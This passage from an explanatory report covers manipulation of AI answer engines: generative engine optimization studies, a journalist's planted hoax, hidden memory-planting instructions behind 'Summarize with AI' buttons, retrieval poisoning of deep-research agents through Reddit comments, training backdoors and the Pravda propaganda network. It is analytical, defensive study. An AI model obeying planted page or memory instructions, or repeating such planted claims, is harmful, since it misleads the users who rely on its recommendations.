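The 100,000 documents contained facts about fictional people, such as where someone studied. The model was small, with 1.1 billion parameters. With the label after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of label was also right 47.3% of the time. Random eight-digit labels reduced that to 39.8%.

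Repeating the labels increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose. Putting the label only at the end of each document avoided most of the extra text but worked poorly unless the model recited the rest of the document before giving the label, which makes every answer longer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) extended the idea by teaching models to link content and labels through a range of exercises, and improved citation by up to 32 percentage points over inserting labels alone.

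The open web would be a much harder test. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, each fact appeared in only one document, and the software kept the model from inventing labels. A claim about a popular antivirus program may appear on thousands of pages, so the model may give the label of a page that supports the claim but isn't the one it learned from. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A model trained that way could cite Wikipedia for something it learned mostly from a forum, making its knowledge look better sourced than it was.

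### Counting origins instead of pages

A claim can be false even when its origin is known. The vendor's press release may have a valid signature and a certified date, and may be the first document to claim that Product A stopped every virus, but the claim can still be false. The original can even be less accurate than a copy, for example if a newspaper corrects an error when it republishes an article.

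A claim's origin matters most when a system treats agreement as evidence, because the weighted votes described earlier work only if the system identifies copies. These include propaganda republished through apparently unrelated sites.

Comparing texts reveals only some shared origins. If two journalists attend the same vendor's briefing and test nothing themselves, their articles can have no shingles in common even though they depend on the same evidence. To count the evidence for Product A properly, a system would have to trace each article back to whoever ran the test, and articles don't always name that person.

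## Search optimization aimed at AI answers

Website owners have used search engine optimization (SEO) for decades to try to rank higher in Google's results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of shaping web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. Some GEO makes pages clearer, but some is disguised advertising, and fraudsters use similar methods.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

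*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and reported that it could raise a website's visibility by up to 40%. People often repeat this number as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, but the experiment measured something narrower.

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 queries, including real Google and Bing searches and essay questions from an Oxford college, and saved the text of Google's top five results for each. They ran their main tests on 1,000 of these queries. For each one, they chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and gave all five pages to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. They then measured how much of the answer cited the rewritten page.

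Their main measure, the position-adjusted word count, gives more credit for sentences near the top:

$$\text{Imp}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here *r* is the answer, *S_c* is the set of sentences that cite page *c*, *S_r* is the set of all its sentences, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is the sentence's position, and |*S*| is the number of sentences. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all cited pages. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, a plain word count would give every page 25%. The adjusted measure gives 35% to the page cited in the first sentence and 17% to the page cited in the last.

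An unedited page averaged a 19.3% share of the answer, close to an equal share among five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, which is the source of the headline figure. Because the model had already been given the page, the experiment could not show whether the edit would help a search engine find it. It also could not show whether anyone would visit the page. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried 200 queries on Perplexity, where quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%. They had to upload the pages as files because Perplexity did not let them choose its sources.

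When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115% on average, while the top page's share fell by 30%. They saw this as good news for small businesses that can't compete for links. But a page with a small share can easily double it, and the measure doesn't show whether the fifth page deserved more space than the first.

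### Tests with more products and more competitors

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits on about 1,900 queries, at least half of them about products to buy. It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the edit. The table compares the two studies on general web questions, where both gave the model about five pages.

| Edit | Share of the answer in the 2023 study (unedited: 19.3%) | Places gained in the 2025 study |
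|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +0.03 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +0.03 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +0.01 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +0.02 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | −0.04 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | −0.07 |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7% | Not tested |

Across six subject areas, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini. All three involved shopping or video games, not question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit helped significantly. The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier. Still, a website owner who added statistics because of the first study might have ranked lower in the second study's citation order.

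Moving an unedited page to the top of the material given to the model had a much larger effect than editing the page. The move raised the page 0.87 places on web questions and 2.77 places for retail products, while the best edit in retail raised it 0.36 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary SEO, which tries to improve a page's position in search, still matters more than rewriting the page for the model.

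They also found that the benefit shrank as more competitors used the same edit and approached zero when all of them did. This is partly because ten products can't all move up a list of ten. The first antivirus vendor to adopt a successful technique might gain customers, but it would lose that advantage once its rivals copied it, and all of them would still have the expense.

### Edits that help at one stage and hurt at another

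Neither study tested whether a search engine would still find the page after the edit. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system for *SAGEO Arena*, with 171,003 web pages, a retriever, a reranker and GPT-5-mini to write the answers. They rewrote pages that had reached the model, put them back in the collection and ran the same queries again.

Editing the main text usually did harm. Averaged over ten methods, it reduced the pages' presence in the retriever's top 20 by 9% and their citations by 6%, and 16% of the pages fell out of the reranker's top ten. One rewrite replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence", a word that few people would type into a search box. The biggest losses came from AutoGEO, which learns what answer engines prefer and rewrites pages to match. In the complete system, it cut presence in the top 20 by 36% and citations by 22%. *What Generative Search Engines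 Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), the paper presenting AutoGEO, reports that the method beats earlier ones without making the engine's answers worse.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the damage. Every page began in the reranker's top ten, so edits could push pages out but never bring new ones in. The main retriever also matched words, which put reworded pages at a disadvantage. With a retriever based on embeddings, the average loss at the first stage fell from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's fell from 36% to 2%.

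Editing only the title, headings and other descriptive fields worked better, increasing presence in the retriever's top 20 by 22% but citations by only 2%. Titles may matter even more in products that give the model little else to read, as ChatGPT's fast mode seems to do.

Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

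Suppose an engine searches for 60% of questions, retrieves the antivirus vendor's page in 10% of those searches, and cites it in 30% of the cases where it retrieves it. The page appears in 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.8% of answers. A consultant's rewrite raises the citation rate by 40%, from 30% to 42%, but removes some of the words that matched searches, so the retrieval rate drops to 6%. The page now appears in only 1.5% of answers, although the consultant can truthfully report a 40% improvement in the citation rate.

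### Results on live products

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 invented brands on a real website. Each brand had six versions of the same product, with identical specifications, nearly identical prices and different wording. One version was the original, and GEO methods produced the other five. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the addresses of all six pages and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to several models without web access, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

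| Version | ChatGPT ranked it first | Grok | Gemini | Claude, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 44.9% |
| Added statistics | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| E-GEO | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% |

Versions written with two other methods, E-GEO and CORE, never came first more than 9% of the time. If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. E-GEO rewrites a page using instructions that researchers refined to improve product rankings. CORE adds text to a page, has a model rank the result, and keeps revising the text to move the product up.

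CORE's lead on ChatGPT is weak evidence that it works generally, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the versions that weren't winning. Grok and Gemini provide better evidence because their rankings weren't used this way. Even so, any two of the three products ranked the same version first for only 49% to 66% of brands. Claude usually ranked the CORE version last, so text optimized for some models can rank poorly on another.

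The order of the links mattered too. With equal prices, CORE won 93.8% of ChatGPT's rankings when its page was first in the list and 73.8% when it was last. On Gemini, it won 82.5% with shuffled links but only 23.8% in one fixed order and 28.8% in the reverse order. Order alone doesn't easily explain a gap that large, so the Gemini results may be unstable.

This experiment tested how engines choose among pages they were given. Being discovered is much harder. Martinez describes Sharma's study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but suggested them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions that didn't name them.

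There is even less evidence about visitors and sales. In another study that Martinez reviews, Watanabe and Nakayashiki found that visits from ChatGPT to a website grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimized some pages, but visits to the pages they had not optimized also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for this trend, the researchers estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82. A check using a false start date suggested that even this increase could be due to chance. Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across products on whether engines discover a page or on what readers do next.

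### Better evidence or the appearance of it

A quotation or a number can make a page more useful. For example, readers can better judge the antivirus laboratory's result if the page includes the date of the test and the number of viruses used. The vendor could also add "experts agree that Product A is the leading choice", which looks like evidence but gives readers no information.

In one example from the original GEO experiment, the model rewriting a page about robots at work added that there had been "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". The page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez points out that the experiment did not strongly require such additions to be true.

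Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten product descriptions against the specifications. All 80 descriptions with added statistics contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". This is unsurprising, because the instructions for this method allow hypothetical data. These descriptions seldom ranked first, but on ChatGPT their average rank was 3.2, better than the originals' 5.3.

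The check flagged one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but it covered only the numbers in them, so the other 79 could still contain false claims made in words. All five methods also rewrote the customer reviews. That is harmless when the brand and its customers are fictional, but a real shop that did it would be attributing statements to customers who never made them.

Martinez proposes four tests for legitimate optimization:

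- The facts and their qualifications stay true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs people and contains no hidden commands to a model.
- The author discloses any commercial interest and represents competitors fairly.

Clearer headings and a real test result would usually pass these tests, while an invented testimonial would fail however naturally it read. The tests are sensible, but an answer engine can apply only some of them using the page alone. It can look for hidden commands, but it would need outside information to check whether a testimonial is real.

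Some GEO advice concerns other people's websites. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search strongly favours "earned media", meaning independent coverage, over companies' own pages and social media, and advises companies to seek more of it. A company can reasonably follow this advice by persuading a laboratory to test a good product. Paying for an article that looks like independent coverage gives the engine the same outward signal without the independent judgement. Martinez cautions that Chen's research was observational and had industry support, so it doesn't prove that more coverage causes more recommendations.

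### The hot-dog champion and the "best of" list

In 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed that a false claim needs little optimization to appear in AI answers if it has no competition. He published a made-up story on his blog saying that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Germain writes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that both tools repeated the claim to people who asked, and that the trick took only 20 minutes. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he tried it after receiving a tip that such tools were easy to manipulate.

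Germain's hoax exploited retrieval. Few people write about how many hot dogs journalists can eat, so a search on the subject returned little except his post. Defences that compare sources don't help when there is only one. An engine could still have detected that the only evidence for Germain's title came from Germain, and either disclosed this or declined to answer.

After the story came out, Gizmodo found that Google's AI answers now stated that there were no known prominent technology journalists with a reputation for competitive hot-dog eating. After further prompting, they mentioned a "misinformation case" and attributed the finding to "a recent study", without linking to the BBC's report. ChatGPT had also stopped repeating the claim. News coverage alone could have changed the answers, because a search would now return articles explaining that the claim was false. The corrections therefore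 don't show that either company fixed the general problem. A small firm's false claim about its own product would rarely get such publicity.

Companies similarly publish "best of" lists that rank themselves first. The antivirus vendor might write "The 10 best antivirus programs of 2026", put Product A at the top and describe nine competitors less warmly. The title closely matches the searches that answer engines write, which helps the page get retrieved. The model can then repeat the page's ranking in its answer.

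A self-promotional list can be useful when the company explains its criteria and says that it is one of the competitors. A reader on the company's website can usually tell whose list it is and allow for that. When an answer engine turns the list into "Product A is widely rated the best", the reader can no longer tell that the rating came from the product's maker. An engine could prevent this by naming the source in the sentence, as in "the maker of Product A ranks it first".

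Other methods try to influence the model's choice after retrieval by adding text to a page that tells the model what to prefer. Martinez describes an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which this raised the share of answers recommending a fictional camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages and the products have since changed, so the figures show that the weakness existed but not how common it is today. Puerto and colleagues note that Nestaas's team found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller has a reason to attack even though all would be better off if nobody did.

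### Telling an assistant to remember a source

Microsoft (2026) described a different method, which it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request includes an instruction to remember the website as a trusted source or to recommend the company in future.

This attack exploits the assistant's memory, so its effect could appear weeks later in an unrelated conversation. The user might ask which antivirus program to buy and get an answer influenced by an instruction they never knowingly gave. Since ChatGPT may include saved memories in its search queries, a planted memory could in principle affect both which pages it looks for and how it treats them.

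The method also gets around the rule that models should ignore commands in web pages, because the command arrives in the user's own message. To catch it, an assistant has to recognise that a website wrote the request on the user's behalf.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such requests from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security company. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

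Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many changed a recommendation. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security software and uses the report to explain how its products can detect these links, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. The requests it quotes are fairly strong evidence in themselves, since it's hard to think of an innocent reason to hide such an instruction behind a summary button. Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

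### Fake support numbers and phishing pages

Fraudsters have more to gain from a single answer than most marketers do. If someone asks for a bank's phone number and the engine repeats one that a criminal published, the caller may hand over passwords or money. Someone who gets a bad antivirus recommendation has time to read other reviews, but someone with an urgent problem may call the number immediately, without opening the page it came from.

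According to Google's spam policies, hackers use security flaws to add pages to other people's websites, often to manipulate search engines or attempt phishing. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its website, so a page planted on a respected site may start with an advantage.

A fake support number exploits retrieval and succeeds if no later check catches it. An engine could reduce the risk by taking a company's phone number only from that company's own website. This rule would be easier to apply than a general test of trustworthiness, because contact details usually have one right source. It would still depend on the engine knowing the company's real web address, which criminals try to imitate.

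### Google's rule against manipulating AI answers

In May 2026, Google extended its spam policies to AI answers. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the policies' old introduction defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google says it finds violations through automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers.

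Many of the practices the policies cover are older than AI answers. They include hiding text from human readers, stuffing pages with keywords, paying for articles with links meant to raise a site's ranking, and generating large numbers of pages that add little value. A company that uses these practices to get into an AI Overview now clearly breaks the same rules as one that uses them to move up the list of links.

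The limit of acceptable GEO is less clear. Nearly everyone who edits a page for answer engines hopes to change the engines' answers, so a very broad reading of "manipulate" would cover most of the industry. Google's examples often depend on purpose, such as whether someone created pages mainly to influence rankings or to help users. The same list of antivirus programs could serve both purposes, and Google can see its text and links but has to infer why the vendor published it.

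Little public evidence exists of how Google enforces the new wording. Schwartz reports the change but names no site that Google has punished under it. Germain's hoax disappeared from AI Overviews, but it had received so much press coverage that its removal isn't evidence of a penalty. Pages move up and down in search results for many reasons, so to measure enforcement, researchers would need to track manipulative pages over time and compare them with similar honest ones.

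The rule also applies only to Google Search. A site that Google demotes could still reach ChatGPT's users through OpenAI's own index. A company that plants a memory in someone's assistant doesn't need to appear in Google's results.

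## Planted text in forums, wikis and propaganda sites

Germain's hot-dog hoax worked because almost nobody else had written about the subject. The antivirus vendor lacks that advantage because search engines already rank plenty of pages about antivirus software. But some of those pages are forum threads, wiki articles and videos with comments, and anyone can add text to them. Retrieval poisoning means planting text where a system will retrieve it, to change its answers. Companies, protesters and propagandists have all tried it.

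### Why the same threads keep turning up

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied answer engines that run many searches for a single question and write a long report with citations. They found that the searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running more of them may not give the agent the wider range of sources that should make it harder to fool.

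The researchers started with 16 questions on 11 topics, such as the best antivirus software, how to cancel a broadband contract and where to eat Mexican food near Austin. A language model reworded each question ten times, for a total of 176. They put these to three agents with public code, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. On at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same editable page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of the question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

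Some of this repetition comes from the design, because eleven versions of one question ought to find similar pages. But real users also ask the same question in different words, so the overlap isn't artificial. The amount of repetition depends heavily on the topic. A broadband company has little reason to explain clearly how to leave it, so a thread where former customers share their experiences may be the best page available. STORM found 48 recurring pages of user-generated content for the broadband questions, six for antivirus software and one for weight-loss supplements, where the researchers think health authorities' websites dominate.

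A new comment on one of these threads benefits from the search ranking the thread already has because of its links, its visitors and the site it belongs to. The antivirus vendor had to pay a newspaper for a similar advantage. The search engine can pass the comment to the model along with the rest of the page, and a citation to Reddit looks the same whoever wrote the sentence.

In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman argues that research agents have in effect left the judging of sources to forum moderators and Wikipedia editors, most of them volunteers, just as companies are putting them under more strain. Their record is uneven. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

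### What a single altered page did

Zhang and colleagues used software that sat between each agent and the search engine, rather than posting anything on the web. When a chosen page appeared in the search results, the software added a sentence to it promoting an invented product or service. Otherwise, the agent saw ordinary results. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to one page per topic for each agent.

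| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report then named the invented product | Named it, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

No report named the product unless the altered page had reached the agent, so the last column is the product of the other two:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{reached}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{reached})$$

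For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. When the altered page reached the agent, 38% to 51% of reports contained the planted material. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product. The loose wording of the paper's abstract could suggest that the higher range applies to all runs.

The planted sentence had thirteen words and made up about a third of what the agents saw of the altered page. Reddit blocks simple programs from loading its threads, so the agents worked from the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link, which were only about 25 words long for an ordinary page. The experiment assumed that the search engine would include the planted sentence in its extract. A real search engine chooses a few words from a thread that may have hundreds of comments, so a real comment would probably reach the agent less often than it did in the experiment.

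In a second test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words. This time they altered up to three pages per topic, adding a passage of about 130 words to the end of each. The planted passages made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved in a typical run, but when one reached an agent, the report named the product 30% to 53% of the time. Across all runs, reports named the product 18% to 31% of the time. Surrounding the planted text with honest comments reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

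The agents' designs help explain the differences between them. Co-STORM adds every search extract to its notes, and it cited the altered page every time its search returned that page. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, so it sometimes left out the planted text.

The results also varied by subject. When the altered page reached STORM, the agent named an invented roadside assistance company every time but never named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown currency. For antivirus software, the three agents named the invented program in 20% to 60% of the reports that the altered page could have influenced. Those percentages are rough because there were only 11 antivirus questions per agent.

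Zhang's experiment doesn't test his claim to 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. Schuster and colleagues found that models do favour a government agency over a social media user when the two disagree. But a planted recommendation rarely contradicts another source. No official website states that an invented restaurant doesn't exist, so the agent has no conflict to resolve and can add the name to its list.

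### Supplements and commercial products

Zhang and colleagues ran a further simulation after hearing that supplement forums were already dealing with this kind of spam. They adapted 460 questions from posts on such forums, all about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The altered extract reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the fake compound. That rate is lower than in the main test, but a bad supplement recommendation could harm someone who acts on it.

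The researchers did not attack any commercial product, because they could not intercept searches on a company's own servers and considered it unethical to publish planted text on the live web. Instead, they put the 176 questions to two commercial agents and examined the citations. User-generated pages made up 623 of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (12.1%) and three of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research (0.4%).

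The gap suggests the two companies treat forums very differently, though it doesn't show where the difference arises. OpenAI's agent might not retrieve forum pages, or it might read them and cite something else. ChatGPT's ordinary search fetched hundreds of Reddit pages in Mohanadasan's sample and cited only 11, so a low citation count doesn't rule out influence. Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages in answers to more than one question on the same topic, which makes it look more exposed. But Gemini uses a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and nobody outside Google knows what checks it applies to forum pages.

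### Defences against planted comments

The obvious defence is to stop using sites that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms in Co-STORM and ran all 176 questions again. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it worked with 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Another language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coverage and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

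The abstract states that blocking these sites "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the loss is very small, at 0.04 points. The researchers doubt that their measures capture what is missing. A grading model mainly rewards a well-written report, and GPT-4o-mini can write one from almost any set of pages. The grading model may not detect that a report lacks a customer's account of trying to cancel her contract. The doubt is reasonable, but it leaves unknown how much blocking harms the reports. Readers with first-hand knowledge of a subject could judge that better. Blocking removes the volunteer antivirus tester's forum posts along with the vendor's, and it does nothing about hacked pages or editable sites that aren't on the list.

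A more selective defence would screen each extract for signs of manipulation. The researchers tried three detectors based on how easily a language model can predict a text. Such detectors easily catch the garbled strings of words that earlier attacks often used. In this experiment, however, a language model had written the planted sentences, so they were more predictable than the average Reddit comment. Filtering out unpredictable text would therefore have removed real people's comments and kept the advertising.

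The detectors did poorly even when reversed to flag text for being too smooth. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.68 means a detector shown one planted and one ordinary extract would pick out the planted one 68% of the time. At that level, an operator who wanted to catch most planted comments would also have to discard a large share of honest ones, including some that are just well written.

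A capable language model might do better by reading each extract and judging it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page by 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how many planted comments such a check would catch. The judgement is hard even for a person. As Zhang pointed out to 404 Media, people post honest comments about restaurants they like, and a moderator can't forbid those comments just because they might influence a model.

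The last option is to inspect the finished report. The researchers compared each affected report with a clean one on the same question and found them very similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against one another, though that comparison is somewhat unfair because they usually answered differently worded questions. Still, a report with one of its five recommendations changed will look normal to almost any general test, and an operator has no clean copy to compare it with.

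The experiment did not include defences such as RobustRAG. These might drop a product mentioned in only one comment, but they would also drop a good product mentioned on only one forum.

### What moderators have done

In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were spamming the forum to get into chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

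Zhang and colleagues write that a supplement forum changed its rules after early publicity about their work. But 404 Media had reported the r/biohackers ban a week before it covered the paper, and the moderators blamed spam they had seen themselves. The ban is therefore independent evidence that companies were already using spam to try to influence chatbots' answers. It doesn't show that they succeeded, because neither the moderators nor the press measured whether the spam had changed any answers.

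The ban has the same drawback as blocking forums altogether. Before it, people who had used these drugs could freely share their experiences, including bad ones that sellers would prefer to hide. Now they can do so only in one thread a week, while a company that wants to advertise can move to a forum with less active moderators. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Reddit says its improved systems block 23 million views of spam a day and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Those are Reddit's own figures for spam in general, and a single plausible sentence from an established account would be much harder to detect.

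### Poisoning a search and poisoning a model

Press reports often use "poisoning" for two different attacks. Retrieval poisoning changes the text a model retrieves to answer a question, while training poisoning changes the data used to train it.

| | Retrieval poisoning | Training poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text has to be | On a page that the search returns | In the collection used to train the model |
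| When it takes effect | Once the search index has the new text | After a developer trains a model on it |
| Whom it affects | People whose questions bring up that page | Potentially anyone who uses the model |
| How to undo it | Remove or block the page | Train the model again, or train it further |

An early example of the first kind was PoisonedRAG, an attack presented at a security conference in 2025. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, adding a few malicious texts to a system's document collection made the system give the attackers' chosen answers to specific questions. The attackers needed write access to the collection, which is unrealistic for a company's private files. In the Cornell experiment, the attacker didn't need special access, because anyone can post on a public forum, and didn't need to know the exact question.

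In the best-known study of training poisoning, also from October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in language models of several sizes. Larger models, which had trained on far more text, did not need more planted documents. The backdoor was very narrow and only made the models produce gibberish after a phrase that ordinary users would never type. The result doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat any lie, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. The experiment didn't test whether planted documents could change a model's answers about a well-known subject, where they would have to compete with all the accurate ones.

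### The poison forum and the rabies story

The Reddit forum r/poisonai had 46,000 followers by August 2026, after seven months. Its members make up stories, hoping AI companies will collect them. The wider movement wants to make future models less useful by spoiling their training data, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

The forum's best-known success came through retrieval instead. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers included a story, made up by members of the forum, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) repeated the claim as a joke about the error. DuckDuckGo told reporters that someone had "deliberately tricked" its system, and it corrected the answer.

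According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA 49 and an unrelated ABC News report. It did not cite Reddit. Anyone reading the story on the forum would have known from the forum's name and the absurd details that it was a joke. The WKNA 49 article presented it as news, and the ABC link made it look as though a major broadcaster had confirmed it. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because its posts are "clearly satire". That is a fair description of the posts, but when another site copies the claim, readers no longer see the signs that it is satire.

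No major newspaper had reported a president's death, but a system that looked for contradictions would have found few, because newspapers don't publish articles saying that a living president is still alive. To catch the error, the system would have had to treat the lack of coverage by reliable outlets as evidence. That makes sense for an event that all of them would cover, but not for an obscure one.

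DuckDuckGo could fix the answer quickly because the false text was on the web and not in a model's memory. Nobody appears to have shown that the forum has damaged a model through training. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that the group does much the same thing as marketers, and that people call it poisoning or marketing depending on their point of view.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat. Its roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is nearly 10,000 a day. The sites publish almost no original material. They copy from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, and about 40 of them are in Russian, with web addresses that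 refer to parts of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots instead of people. The group called this "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing a strategy of getting into the data that chatbots retrieve, but its headline refers to training data. People have since used "grooming" to mean both.

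Copying suits this purpose even if nobody reads the sites, because models tend to favour a claim that appears several times, and 150 sites carrying the same article can look like 150 sources. The network may also gain standing from better-known websites. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, cites a finding that Wikipedia has quoted sources in the network. A false claim looks much better supported with a reference in Wikipedia than on an unknown news site.

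### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned how much the network had achieved. They proposed that chatbots cite it mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search may return only Pravda articles.

On 22 April 2025, they ran 13 prompts through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to back up a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, while Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

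Three prompts were about well-known false claims that reputable outlets had debunked. The other ten, five of them from NewsGuard's report, were about narrow details that mainstream outlets had mostly ignored. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to these ten. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if the network had corrupted chatbots generally, its links would have appeared for both kinds of prompt.

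They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But in their own results, about a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one answer clearly identified it as a source of disinformation.

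Later studies have reported both higher and lower rates than NewsGuard's. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the British think tank Demos of AI answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream coverage and found much higher rates.

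| Study | What it tested | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | Pravda claims, three of them widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% |
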